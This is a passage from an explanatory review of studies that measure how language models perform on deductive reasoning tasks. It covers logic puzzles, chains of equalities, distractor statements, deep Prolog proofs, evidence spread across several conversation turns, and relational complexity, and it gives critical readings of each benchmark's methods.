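Of the ten models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, eight scored lower on puzzles with more barely supported features, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.59. The two weakest models showed no significant correlation, probably because they solved so little. Choudhary and colleagues contrast these puzzles with one in Engenni, a Nigerian language. Every model solved that puzzle, which has two more examples than it needs. But it also has no prefixes or suffixes to work out, which could explain equally well why it was easy. Puzzles with many barely supported features also tend to have many features overall, so the correlation only suggests that spare examples help. Confirming it would require an experiment that added examples to the same puzzle.

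### Chains of equalities

A task without a grid shows more directly how extra statements can help. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of equalities such as $a = b$ and $b = c$, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. The only rule needed is that if $a = b$ and $b = c$, then $a = c$. For each pair of variables, a program included an equality with a fixed probability. Raising that probability adds statements without adding variables.

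With 144 variables there are 10,296 possible equalities. The effect of adding them changes along the way:

- With about 72 equalities, each variable appears in one on average. Many variables have no connection to each other, and those that do often have a long chain between them.
- With about 358, each variable appears in about five. Almost all of them now belong to one connected group, and most pairs have a fairly short chain between them.
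- With all 10,296, a single statement answers every question.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, made most of its errors nearer the lower of these numbers, where the average chain was longest. Its error rate there stayed below 3.5% and fell as further equalities shortened the chains. The error rate also rose with chain length, from 0.04% at three steps to 0.78% at seven.

DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning off, by contrast, got 4.4% of questions wrong when one equality gave the answer, 58% when it took two and about 85% when it took three. Its errors peaked near 358 equalities, and just beyond that point its error rate was above 80%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because, like the RuleTaker models, it answers "no" when it finds no direct statement. Around 358 equalities, nearly every pair of variables is equal but only about 3% of pairs are directly stated to be equal, so answering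 this way is wrong almost every time.

DeepSeek-R1 did worst on the lists with the longest chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did badly on any list with a chain to follow. The number of statements doesn't predict either model's accuracy unless one also knows how the statements connect.

Newer reasoning models made few errors with 144 variables. The error rates of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini both peaked at about 1%. DeepSeek-R1's error rate still exceeded 10% at its worst point when Zheng and colleagues tested up to 200 variables.

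### Statements that the answer does not need

Distractors make a problem longer without making the shortest proof longer. Their cost depends on how much work it takes to recognise them.

In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) built puzzles in which they could vary three things separately. Each puzzle describes a few people and then lists changes to apply in order, such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music". The final question is about one attribute of one person, for example the colour of Brent's socks. These statements change the situation instead of ruling out answers, so they are not clues in the usual sense, but the puzzles still test whether a model can carry results from one step to the next.

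One setting controls the complexity of the situation, from 1 to 10, by raising the number of people, attributes and conditions per statement together. A second sets the number of statements, from 20 to 250, and a third sets the share of statements that change the person in the question, from 5% to 95%. Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 reasoning models, the newest from 2025.

Accuracy fell as the number of statements rose. GPT-5's accuracy went from 100% with 20 statements to 98% with 50 and 76% with 250, while o3's went from 99% to 98% and then 68%. No other model stayed above 50% with 250 statements. Raising the complexity from 1 to 10 lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 100% to 82%. Each question asks for a single value, so the scoring cannot explain the lower accuracy.

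Kaiser and colleagues conclude that length is the main constraint. Their comparison of length with complexity depends on the ranges they chose, because an extra statement and a step in complexity have no common unit. The limit of 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and reply combined also explains some of the fall in accuracy. With 250 statements, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hit that limit on 268 of 350 puzzles, so its low score there mainly reflects how much it writes. GPT-5 hit the limit on 32, which account for more than a third of its failures.

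Most models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the statements were relevant, meaning that they concerned the person in the question. GPT-5 scored 97% with few relevant statements, 89% in the middle range and 91% with many. This may be because assuming that none of the statements apply, or that all of them do, is usually right at the extremes but often wrong in between.

With 250 statements, most models did about as badly when 12 of the statements changed the person as when 238 did. This makes sense because the solver has to compare a statement's conditions with what Brent is wearing or doing at that moment to find out whether it applies to him. A distractor in these puzzles therefore takes almost as much work as a statement that matters.

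Many of the distractors that Bruun and Smart used are much easier to dismiss, such as a random fact that somebody knows. They wrote five for each puzzle and made copies with only one or none, so the comparison uses the same puzzles. Averaged over all sizes, one distractor lowered o3-mini's puzzle-level accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and five lowered it by 3.2. Accuracy on small puzzles barely changed, but with four houses and five attributes, five distractors lowered it by 15 points (standard error 7).

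Bruun and Smart think this fully explains why o3-mini solved only 42% of their puzzles of that size, compared with 88% of a similarly sized class in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. But adding back 15 points gives 57%, which leaves a gap of 31 points. Some of that gap may come from the large standard error and the mix of grid sizes in Lin and colleagues' class, but Bruun and Smart's additional types of clue may also have made their puzzles harder.

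Distractors can make a puzzle harder even when it takes fewer steps to solve. In one of Choi and colleagues' Korean tasks, a model reads a conversation about a family and has to name the relationship between two people. The easy puzzles need four or five steps and contain 15 irrelevant remarks, while the hard ones need only two or three steps but contain 112. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 77% on the easy puzzles to 31% on the hard ones. The distractors may not explain the whole drop, because the hard puzzles also more often involve naming close relatives whose Korean kinship terms differ subtly, such as a father's elder and younger brothers.

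The most realistic distractors come from Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*. They took statements from ontologies (large formal catalogues of how concepts relate), including one of medical terms. The model received a conclusion and a list of statements, and had to pick out the statements that prove the conclusion and write the proof. The distractors were statements close in meaning to the conclusion. The results below, in percent, are for OpenAI's o4-mini on the medical ontology.

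| Distractors per needed statement | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the required format | 92.0 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 61.7 |
| Overlap between chosen and needed statements | 99.5 | 95.5 | 87.7 | 79.0 |
| Proofs that were entirely correct | 80.3 | 73.1 | 64.3 | 56.0 |

The two lower rows include only replies in the required format. If badly formatted replies count as failures, the share of correct proofs drops from 74% to 35%, and formatting accounts for about half of that drop. Some of the badly formatted replies may have been cut off at the 5,000-token limit. Doubling the limit made little difference in a test with one distractor per needed statement, but the researchers did not repeat that test with twenty.

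With only one distractor per needed statement, the number of statements in the proof had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and o4-mini did well on plain chains of any length (every A is a B, every B is a C, and so on), but poorly when the statements fitted together in a more intricate way. For example, every surgeon needs a pass if every surgeon works in some hospital, every hospital is a public building, and anyone who works in some public building needs a pass. This proof uses three statements, as a chain of three does, but the fact about hospitals has to be applied inside the statement about where surgeons work before the rule about passes can be used.

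## What happens when the statements are spread over a long text or many turns?

A longer text lowers accuracy even when the proof stays the same, and a longer proof lowers it further. Models also do worse when the same information is split across several messages instead of given in one. The best evidence on length comes from ProLong, a test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues.

### A proof with four rules

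The problems are short programs in Prolog, a programming language that consists of facts and if-then rules. Al-Negheimish and colleagues translate one of them into office policy. It has four rules:

1. An employee may access a system if they have approval for it and have completed security training.
2. An employee has approval for a system if the system is on the authorised list and the employee has verified status.
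3. An employee has verified status if they have passed a background check.
4. An employee has passed a background check if they have confirmed their identity.

There are also four facts. The payroll system and the HR portal are on the authorised list, Alice has completed the training, and Alice has confirmed her identity. The question is whether Alice may access the HR portal.

The proof is easiest to follow backwards. Alice needs the training, which she has, and approval (rule 1). Approval requires the portal to be on the list, which it is, and Alice to have verified status (rule 2). Verified status requires a background check (rule 3), which requires a confirmed identity (rule 4), which is one of the given facts. The longest path goes through four rules, so the proof depth is 4. The proof uses every statement except the one about payroll.

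The statements in the actual test have no real-world meaning. Rule 1 is `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).`, so knowledge about offices doesn't help, and a model has to account for X and Y swapping places between `p` and `q`.

The generator also works backwards from the question. It writes a rule that would prove the question, gives that rule a random number of conditions, and does the same for each condition until every branch ends in a fact. At least one branch reaches the full depth, while the others may stop earlier. No conclusion has more than one rule, so a solver never has to choose between routes or abandon a wrong one. Finally, the generator shuffles all the statements.

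Each program comes with two questions, one provable and one not. For the unprovable question, the generator copies the facts with different objects and alters one of the copied facts, which breaks the proof. There are 100 programs for every even depth from 0 to 22, which gives 2,400 questions.

Because the generator produces only what a proof needs, a model cannot find a few relevant lines and ignore the rest. The provable question needs every rule but only about half the facts, since the others belong to the unprovable question. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that the proof needs every rule and fact.

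The proofs also branch, so they grow much faster than the depth suggests. These are the medians:

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

A proof at depth 22 therefore combines more than 5,000 statements. A conventional Prolog interpreter finds it in about half a second.

### Where accuracy collapsed

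Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All were almost perfect on the shallowest problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it until depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and ended near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Most of the models approached 50% soon after depth 10, where the text has only about 2,500 tokens, although each model can take in at least 256,000.

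Most of the errors were provable statements that the models called "unprovable". The models gave this answer more often as the problems grew, although exactly half the questions at every depth were provable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable questions and got 91 of the 100 unprovable ones right, for an overall accuracy of about 47%. The RuleTaker models of 2020 erred in the same direction. A model has to complete every branch of the proof to answer "provable", so failing to find a single fact is enough to make it answer "unprovable".

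A model can therefore answer "unprovable" correctly by luck. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.5's 84 correct "unprovable" answers at depth 22 named the fact that was actually missing. Only 34 did, while 21 cited something as missing that the program does support, 15 gave a vague or incomplete argument, and 14 gave no reason. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 11% of the 91 correct answers named the missing fact. GPT-5.5 itself did the sorting, and the researchers checked a tenth of it by hand. OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the model may sometimes have found the missing fact even though the summary doesn't mention it.

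The output limit explains some of the failures. Al-Negheimish and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens per answer, or 82,000 for the three Qwen models from Alibaba. The two Qwen3.5 models often ran out before answering, even at depth 10. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. Copying out the statements in a depth-22 proof once would take nearly 40,000 tokens, so these three models can't have written the whole proof down at that depth. Their low scores there don't show how they would do if they tried to.

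### Separating length from depth

Length and depth rise almost in step in these problems. Al-Negheimish and colleagues first tried to separate their effects with a regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_m + \beta_L L + \beta_D D$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $\alpha_m$ is a baseline for each model, $L$ is the logarithm of the text length and $D$ is the proof depth. $L$ and $D$ are measured in standard deviations. For four of the models, the estimates were $\beta_L = -1.48$ and $\beta_D = -0.15$, though $\beta_D$ was not statistically significant. Taken literally, these estimates imply that an extra standard deviation of $L$ cuts the odds of a right answer by 77%, and an extra standard deviation of $D$ cuts them by 14%.

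Such a split is unreliable when the two quantities rise together. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.97, as here, makes the standard errors about four times as large as with uncorrelated quantities. The data contain hardly any long problems with shallow proofs or short problems with deep proofs, which are needed to tell which factor matters.

The researchers therefore generated 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different depths within each. In the office example, they could use the same text to ask whether Alice may access the portal (depth 4) or whether she has passed a background check (depth 1). They gave these 600 questions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models, the four models in the regression with downloadable weights. The table shows the average accuracy in percent.

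| Depth | Original problems | Tokens | Shared text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 133 | 85.5 | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 197 | 83.3 | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 351 | 77.3 | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 690 | 76.5 | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 1,329 | 74.7 | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 2,543 | 68.3 | 2,604 |

Longer text lowers accuracy on its own. At depth 0, the answer depends only on whether one fact is in the list, yet accuracy was 14 points lower in the longer text. Accuracy fell another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10 while the text stayed the same, so depth matters too. In a new regression on these questions, the estimates were −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both statistically significant.

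Length and depth may not be equally important in general, even though those two numbers are close. Each number is the effect of one standard deviation, and the size of a standard deviation depends on which problems the researchers generated. The average over four models may also hide large differences between them, and some of the errors are probably unfinished answers from the Qwen3.5 models. The four models did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, the two models that did best on the original problems.

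The rerun also doesn't separate the number of consecutive proof steps from the number of statements combined. A deeper conclusion in the same program usually needs many more rules and facts, because the proof branches. The rerun does separate the length of the text from the size of the proof, because most of the text is distractors when the question is shallow.

### Six players and an envelope

In the board game Clue, sold as Cluedo outside North America, players get evidence a little at a time. The 21 cards show six suspects, six weapons and nine rooms. One card of each kind goes into an envelope, and the players hold the other 18. On each turn a player suggests a suspect, a weapon and a room. If another player holds any of those cards, they must show one to the player who made the suggestion, and nobody else sees which.

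The other players can still learn from this. Suppose Ben refutes "Mrs White, kitchen, rope". If you hold the rope and Carla showed you Mrs White three rounds ago, Ben must have the kitchen. Winning requires many such deductions from events several turns apart.

In *How Clued up are LLMs?* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, 2026), three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played Clue against three copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over six games, 4 of the 36 players correctly named all three cards in the envelope. There are 324 possible solutions, so 36 blind guesses would produce about 0.1 correct answers on average. The models clearly beat chance, but they did badly for players with up to 30 rounds of evidence. They got an average of 1.08 of the three cards right, compared with about 0.53 for a player who ruled out only the three cards in their own hand and then guessed.

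The researchers then trained a copy of each model on 50 logic puzzles with worked solutions. In twelve more games, each trained copy played alongside four untrained ones. None of the 72 players found the solution. The trained GPT-4o mini made more correct deductions per game than the untrained copies (13.1 against 10.1) but got fewer cards right at the end (0.58 against 0.88). Training seemed to help Gemini slightly, with 0.83 cards right against 0.71. Each trained model played only twelve times, so these differences are weak evidence about the effect of training. The untrained copies also did worse than in the first six games, which shows how much the scores can vary for reasons other than training.

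*Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, 2026) tested whether record-keeping was the problem in a second set of games with the same two models. Without help, none of the 36 players found the solution, and they averaged 0.81 correct cards out of three. Yet by rounds 17 and 18 they had seen nearly all of the 18 cards outside the envelope, and a player who has seen all 18 only has to name the three that are missing.

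In six other games, a conventional program kept a table for each player showing who could hold which card, updated it after every turn and added it to the prompt. With these tables, 34 of 36 players found the solution. However, the program did much of the deduction as well as storing the information. When only one suspect, weapon and room remained possible, it displayed them as the answer, and 33 of the 36 players were shown this answer before the game ended.

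A third set of games mixed players with and without the table, and even those without it averaged 2.71 correct cards. Ansell and Toney-Wails suspect that the players with the table made more informative suggestions, which helped everyone. If so, the same models can often reach the solution without the table when the evidence is good enough. Both models are also old and small, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

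### A list of constraints is not enough

A plain list of the evidence helps much less than the table of cards, which contained conclusions. Kawada (2026) found this in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, using 816 logic grid, scheduling and seating problems. A simulated user adds one to three constraints per turn for four to ten turns, and after each turn the model has to give a complete arrangement that satisfies all the constraints so far. By the last turn there are about twelve constraints.

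Adding a running list of the constraints to the prompt changed accuracy by −3 to +3 percentage points across four open models. The best method checked each answer with a solver and let the model try again up to twice. Even with this method, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% accuracy on the first turn to 40% on the tenth.

In 98% to 100% of the remaining errors, the recorded constraints were consistent with each other but the model's arrangement broke at least one of them. Kawada calls this forgetting, but a model that remembered every constraint and couldn't find an arrangement that satisfied them all would make the same errors. Later turns also have more constraints to satisfy, which would make them harder even in a single message. To measure the effect of the turns themselves, an experimenter has to give the same problem both in a single message and over several turns.

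### The same problem in one message or several

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split the information in 600 tasks across several messages. The tasks included programming, database queries and school mathematics. In one mathematics problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay will need, then gives one detail per message. If the melting is mentioned last, the model may already have answered three hours.

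Splitting a problem also changes its wording, so the researchers added a third version with all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. The table shows percent accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| Model | Original problem | Pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| o3 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 |
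| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 67.3 |

Across 15 models and all six task types, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. When the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The score near the top of each set of ten fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the task into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and going up to eight did not make it much worse. This pattern differs from the gradual decline with more clues in the grid puzzles, and it fits the researchers' explanation that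 models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to their first attempt.

Repeating the information recovers part of the loss. On four of the task types, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with all the information in one message and 59.1% with one piece per message. When the user restated everything in a final message, it scored 76.6%. That last message contained all the information the model needed, so the remaining loss came from the earlier conversation.

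### Newer models

The gap persists in 2026, though it is smaller in at least one newer model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on the same types of task. The loss from splitting was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and 19.3 for GPT-4o. They capped replies at 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so the newer models might lose less in normal use.

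Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss comes from a model's own earlier replies. They replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. Averaged over five models and six types of task, this raised the score by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations now succeeded, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones now failed. Some of these results would have changed on a second attempt anyway. Still, deleting earlier replies seems to remove useful work as well as mistakes.

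In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested stronger models in harder conversations. Their simulated user revealed details gradually, changed some of them, and switched between tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0% when it received the final problem in one message to 80.5% after six such events. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98.0% to 82.0%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from 96.5% to 79.5%. These drops reflect more than the splitting of a problem across messages, because the models also had to discard outdated details.

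Developers can probably fix much of this problem through training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the performance lost when tasks were split across messages, although the smallest model became worse at tasks given in one message.

Models can also do well with evidence that arrives gradually if they are given all of it again at each step. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) used eleven detective cases from a board game, in which the player visits about 15 locations and answers the case questions again after each one. At every step the model received the full text so far and none of its own earlier answers. Over nine months of 2025, new models' scores rose from the bottom quarter of the human range to roughly the top 5%. The comparison group was only five students, and the cases call for plausible guesses as well as strict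 deduction. The models still did worse relative to the students on the longer cases, although the longest had only about 4,000 words.

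## Does it matter how many items a single step must relate?

It matters for people, whose accuracy falls steeply when a single step involves four or more interacting variables. Language models also do badly on several tests designed to require such steps, but those tests become harder in other ways too, so it is less certain that the number of variables is the cause.

Relational complexity is the number of items that a task's hardest step must relate at once. It can be low even when there are many clues, as in a logic grid puzzle solved one clue at a time.

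### Variables that interact

Halford and colleagues use choosing a restaurant as an example. If the choice depends only on money, it relates two variables, money and the restaurant. The occasion adds a third, because an important one may call for a more expensive place, but mostly when there is plenty of money. Hunger adds a fourth, because it may make people spend more unless they are really poor. Since the effect of each variable depends on the others, a person can't consider them one at a time.

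The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is difficult for a similar reason. It means the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. English speakers can't easily break it into parts, so they have to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once.

Halford and colleagues concluded from earlier psychological experiments that adults can process about one relation among four variables at a time. They describe two ways around this limit. Segmentation splits a task into smaller steps, as when someone adds 79 and 86 by adding the units first and carrying the one. Chunking treats several variables as one. A driver who thinks of speed as a single quantity doesn't have to relate distance to time, but can't tell from the speed alone how a longer journey time would change it.

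### How many variables can people handle at once?

To find the limit, an experimenter has to stop people from splitting up the task. Halford and three other psychologists attempted this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar charts of invented data to 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading such graphs, and asked them to complete sentences about how the variables interacted. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Each added variable changes how strongly the others affect the preference.

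In the main comparisons, the researchers kept the amount of text and the number of bars as constant as they could, for instance by comparing two separate three-way interactions with a single four-way one. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction the participants did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

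Later experiments used small puzzles that resemble Sudoku. A grid of four rows and four columns contains some shapes, and each of four shapes may appear only once in every row and column. The participant has to name the shape in one marked cell. There are three levels of complexity:

- **Two items:** one row or column is enough. If the row already has a square, a circle and a triangle, the marked cell is a cross.
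- **Three items:** the solver has to combine one row with one column. The row might have the square and the circle, and the column the triangle.
- **Four items:** the solver has to combine several rows and columns. The row might have two other empty cells, both in columns that already contain a cross, so that the row's cross can only go in the marked cell.

In *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations*, Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues (2025) gave such puzzles to two groups of adults while recording their brain activity. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* reports results for 215 students who had more time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 25%.

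| Participants | Viewing time | Two items | Three items | Four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 adults (Robinson and colleagues) | 5 seconds | 97 | 87 | 66 |
| 45 adults (Robinson and colleagues) | 4.5 seconds | 95 | 81 | 56 |
| 215 students (*Generating distant analogies*) | up to 12 seconds | 96 | 90 | 60 |

Half of the puzzles took two steps, because the students first had to work out another cell and remember it. The students took longer on these puzzles (8.4 seconds on average, compared with 5.9), but their accuracy did not differ significantly. For people, relating more items within a step hurt performance far more than adding a step did. However, the experiment added only one step, so it doesn't show that people cope equally well with long chains of steps.

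### Number puzzles with a hidden rule

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* describes REL, a benchmark designed to test the same idea in language models using number puzzles, evolutionary trees and sets of molecules. *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*, by Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues, gives detailed scores for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, three leading models from late 2025.

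In the number puzzles, one number is missing and the model must choose it from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The prompt does not state the rule. In the simplest puzzles, each row repeats one number. The rows might be 633, 633, 633, then 354, 354, 354, then 761, 761 and a gap, so the answer is 761. These puzzles have a relational complexity of 1, because the solver only has to match one value.

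More complex rules link several grids. The following example has a complexity of 4. It omits a third grid, which obeys the same rule.

| First grid | | | Second grid | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 24 | 29 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 25 | 31 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 17 | 22 | ? |

Each number in the second grid is the sum of the three numbers in the same column of the first grid and the number immediately to the left of the same position. In the first column, the last number in the row counts as the one to the left. The 31, for instance, is 5 + 9 + 9 + 8. The missing number is therefore 5 + 9 + 9 + 7 = 30.

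Finding the rule is harder than applying it, which takes only three additions. Even a solver who knows that the rule adds four numbers from the first grid has 126 ways to choose four positions out of nine.

The next table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over puzzles of different sizes, with the complexity that Fesser and colleagues assign to each rule.

| Rule | Complexity | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
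|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each row repeats one number | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Numbers rise or fall by a fixed amount | 2 | 98.6 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Every row has the same numbers in a different order | row length | 54.2 | 58.8 | 79.8 |
| Last number adds or subtracts all the others in its row | row length | 16.8 | 23.6 | 28.0 |
| Sum of four earlier numbers | 4 | 74.2 | 71.6 | 79.2 |
| Sum of five earlier numbers | 5 | 54.2 | 50.8 | 59.4 |
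| Sum of the neighbouring numbers | 6 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 10.6 |

The size of the grid does not explain these differences. On grids of 30 rows and 30 columns, all three models got at least 91% right with the two simplest rules, but Claude and Gemini fell to about 12% when each row had the same numbers in a different order. Accuracy was higher on larger puzzles for sums of four numbers, rising from 56–64% to 77–87%, and for sums of five, rising from 41–50% to 53–64%. A larger puzzle contains more examples of the rule, which probably makes the rule easier to find.

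### Shared DNA and families of molecules

The biology task concerns features that distantly related species acquired independently. The model receives an evolutionary tree and a DNA sequence for each species, typically 50 species with 1,000 letters each. A program has inserted the same short stretch of DNA, called a motif, into the sequences of some species that are far apart on the tree. The model must determine whether such a group exists and list every species in it. An answer that omits a species or includes an extra one counts as wrong.

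Fesser and colleagues set the complexity equal to the number of species in the group, because the model must track each one's position relative to the others. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Species in the group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 26.6 | 24.0 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 24.7 | 43.0 | 40.0 | 20.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
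| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 44.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Average | 15.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 34.0 | 13.3 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

The average falls from 35% with four species to 1% with 25, but it is also low with two. The low average with two species is probably a side effect of how the researchers built the set. They kept the group at two species when they varied the other settings, so that average includes all the problems with motifs of only three to five letters, which are almost impossible to spot.

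They also ran a regression for each model to estimate how much five properties of the problems contributed to the differences in accuracy. The number of species in the group accounted for 24% of the explainable variance for Claude, 32% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-5.2. The next most important property was the motif's share of the sequence for Claude (7%), the length of the prompt for Gemini (17%) and the distance between species for GPT-5.2 (6%).

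In chemistry, the simplest task is to decide whether all the molecules in a list have the same formula. Its complexity is 2 however long the list is. Gemini got 75.7% right and Claude 70.7%, but GPT-5.2 got 50.1%, no better than chance. Average accuracy rose from 56% with five molecules to 71% with fifty.

A second task, finding the largest structure that all the molecules share, also has a complexity of 2, but the average score was only 38.1%. Fesser and colleagues attribute the difference to "operand complexity", the difficulty of working out each item before relating it to the others. In the third task, the model sees some of the molecules with a given formula and has to list the rest, 29 on average. The models found 26.0% of the missing molecules.

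### Is relational complexity the cause?

Fesser and colleagues conclude that the models' difficulty comes from the number of items they must relate at once. But in several of their comparisons, accuracy changes greatly while that number stays the same.

On grids with nine rows and nine columns, the reordering rule and the add-or-subtract rule both have a complexity of 9, but GPT-5.2 got about 91% right with the first and at most 21% with the second. This is likely because the add-or-subtract rule is much harder to discover. Each of the first eight columns has a hidden plus or minus sign, which makes 256 possible combinations, and a grid with thirty columns has more than 500 million. With the reordering rule, the solver only has to notice that every row contains the same numbers and find the missing one.

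The researchers' reading of Claude's answers to the reordering puzzles supports the same conclusion. Claude often went back and forth between possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude then almost always found the missing number.

Some rules also have a hidden extra step. In the published example of the sum of five numbers, the rule keeps only the remainder after dividing the total by 11, so 31 becomes 9. The prompt does not mention this step, and the four-number example has no similar one. The lower scores with five numbers may therefore have little to do with the fifth number. The neighbouring-numbers rule, on which all three models scored no better than guessing, likewise keeps only the remainder after division by 7. Fesser and colleagues give this rule's complexity as 6, but the published procedure for generating the puzzles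 adds four neighbours. If the puzzles follow that procedure, they have the same complexity as the four-number rule, on which every model scored above 70%.

The paper also counts complexity inconsistently. It assigns the same-formula task a complexity of 2 because a solver can go through the molecules one by one. But a solver can also add up a row one number at a time by keeping a running total, and can look for species with a shared motif by keeping a list and checking one species at a time. Halford and colleagues define a task's complexity by the least demanding strategy available. By that standard, applying the row rule to nine numbers does not require relating nine items at once.

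Longer numbers lower accuracy too. With the reordering rule and nine rows, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 91% with five-digit numbers to 36% with twenty-digit numbers, although the number of items to relate was the same.

In the tree task, as with whole grids, all-or-nothing marking alone could produce most of the decline. If a model identified each species independently and got complete groups of four right 35% of the time, it would get groups of ten right 7% of the time and groups of 25 only 0.1% of the time. The actual averages were slightly higher, at 13% and 1%. When Gemini got a large group wrong, it typically found some of the species and left out others.

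The regression cannot show whether the number of items a step must relate affects accuracy, because the number of species in the group is also the number of names the answer must contain. Complexity's share of the variance is below half for every model, although Fesser and colleagues write that it explains "most of the variance". Accuracy also depends heavily on how easily a model can find the motif. Average accuracy was 25% when the motif made up 25–30% of the sequence and about 1% when it made up less than 5%.

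Another task resembles the human experiment with bar charts. GPT-5.2 was given data on how well a protein worked with every combination of two to six mutations, and had to choose the best description of how the mutations affected one another. Depending on the protein, it was right in 77–83% of cases with two mutations, 16–35% with three, 40–47% with four, 13–16% with five and 7–12% with six. Guessing would be right in 33% of cases with two mutations and 25% with more.

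Accuracy therefore rose from three mutations to four, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it falls steadily with complexity. The scores with five and six mutations are below chance, so GPT-5.2 must have systematically chosen wrong descriptions. One possible reason is that the marking excludes any interaction smaller than 12% of the range of measured values, and this cutoff is not in the published example prompt.

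### More tokens, examples and tools

Fesser and colleagues also tried to remove the drop by giving the models more help. Most of it had little effect:

- Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on two of the number puzzles and by 0.4 points on average in chemistry.
- One solved example raised the chemistry scores by 3 to 7 points on lists with fewer than 20 molecules.
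- Step-by-step instructions for the tree task raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with four species and from 15% to 25% with ten, but left it at 5% with 25.
- Counting the best of five attempts by GPT-5.2 raised its accuracy on the tree task from 47% to 60% with four species, but did not change it with ten or twenty. This test used only 15 questions per group size.

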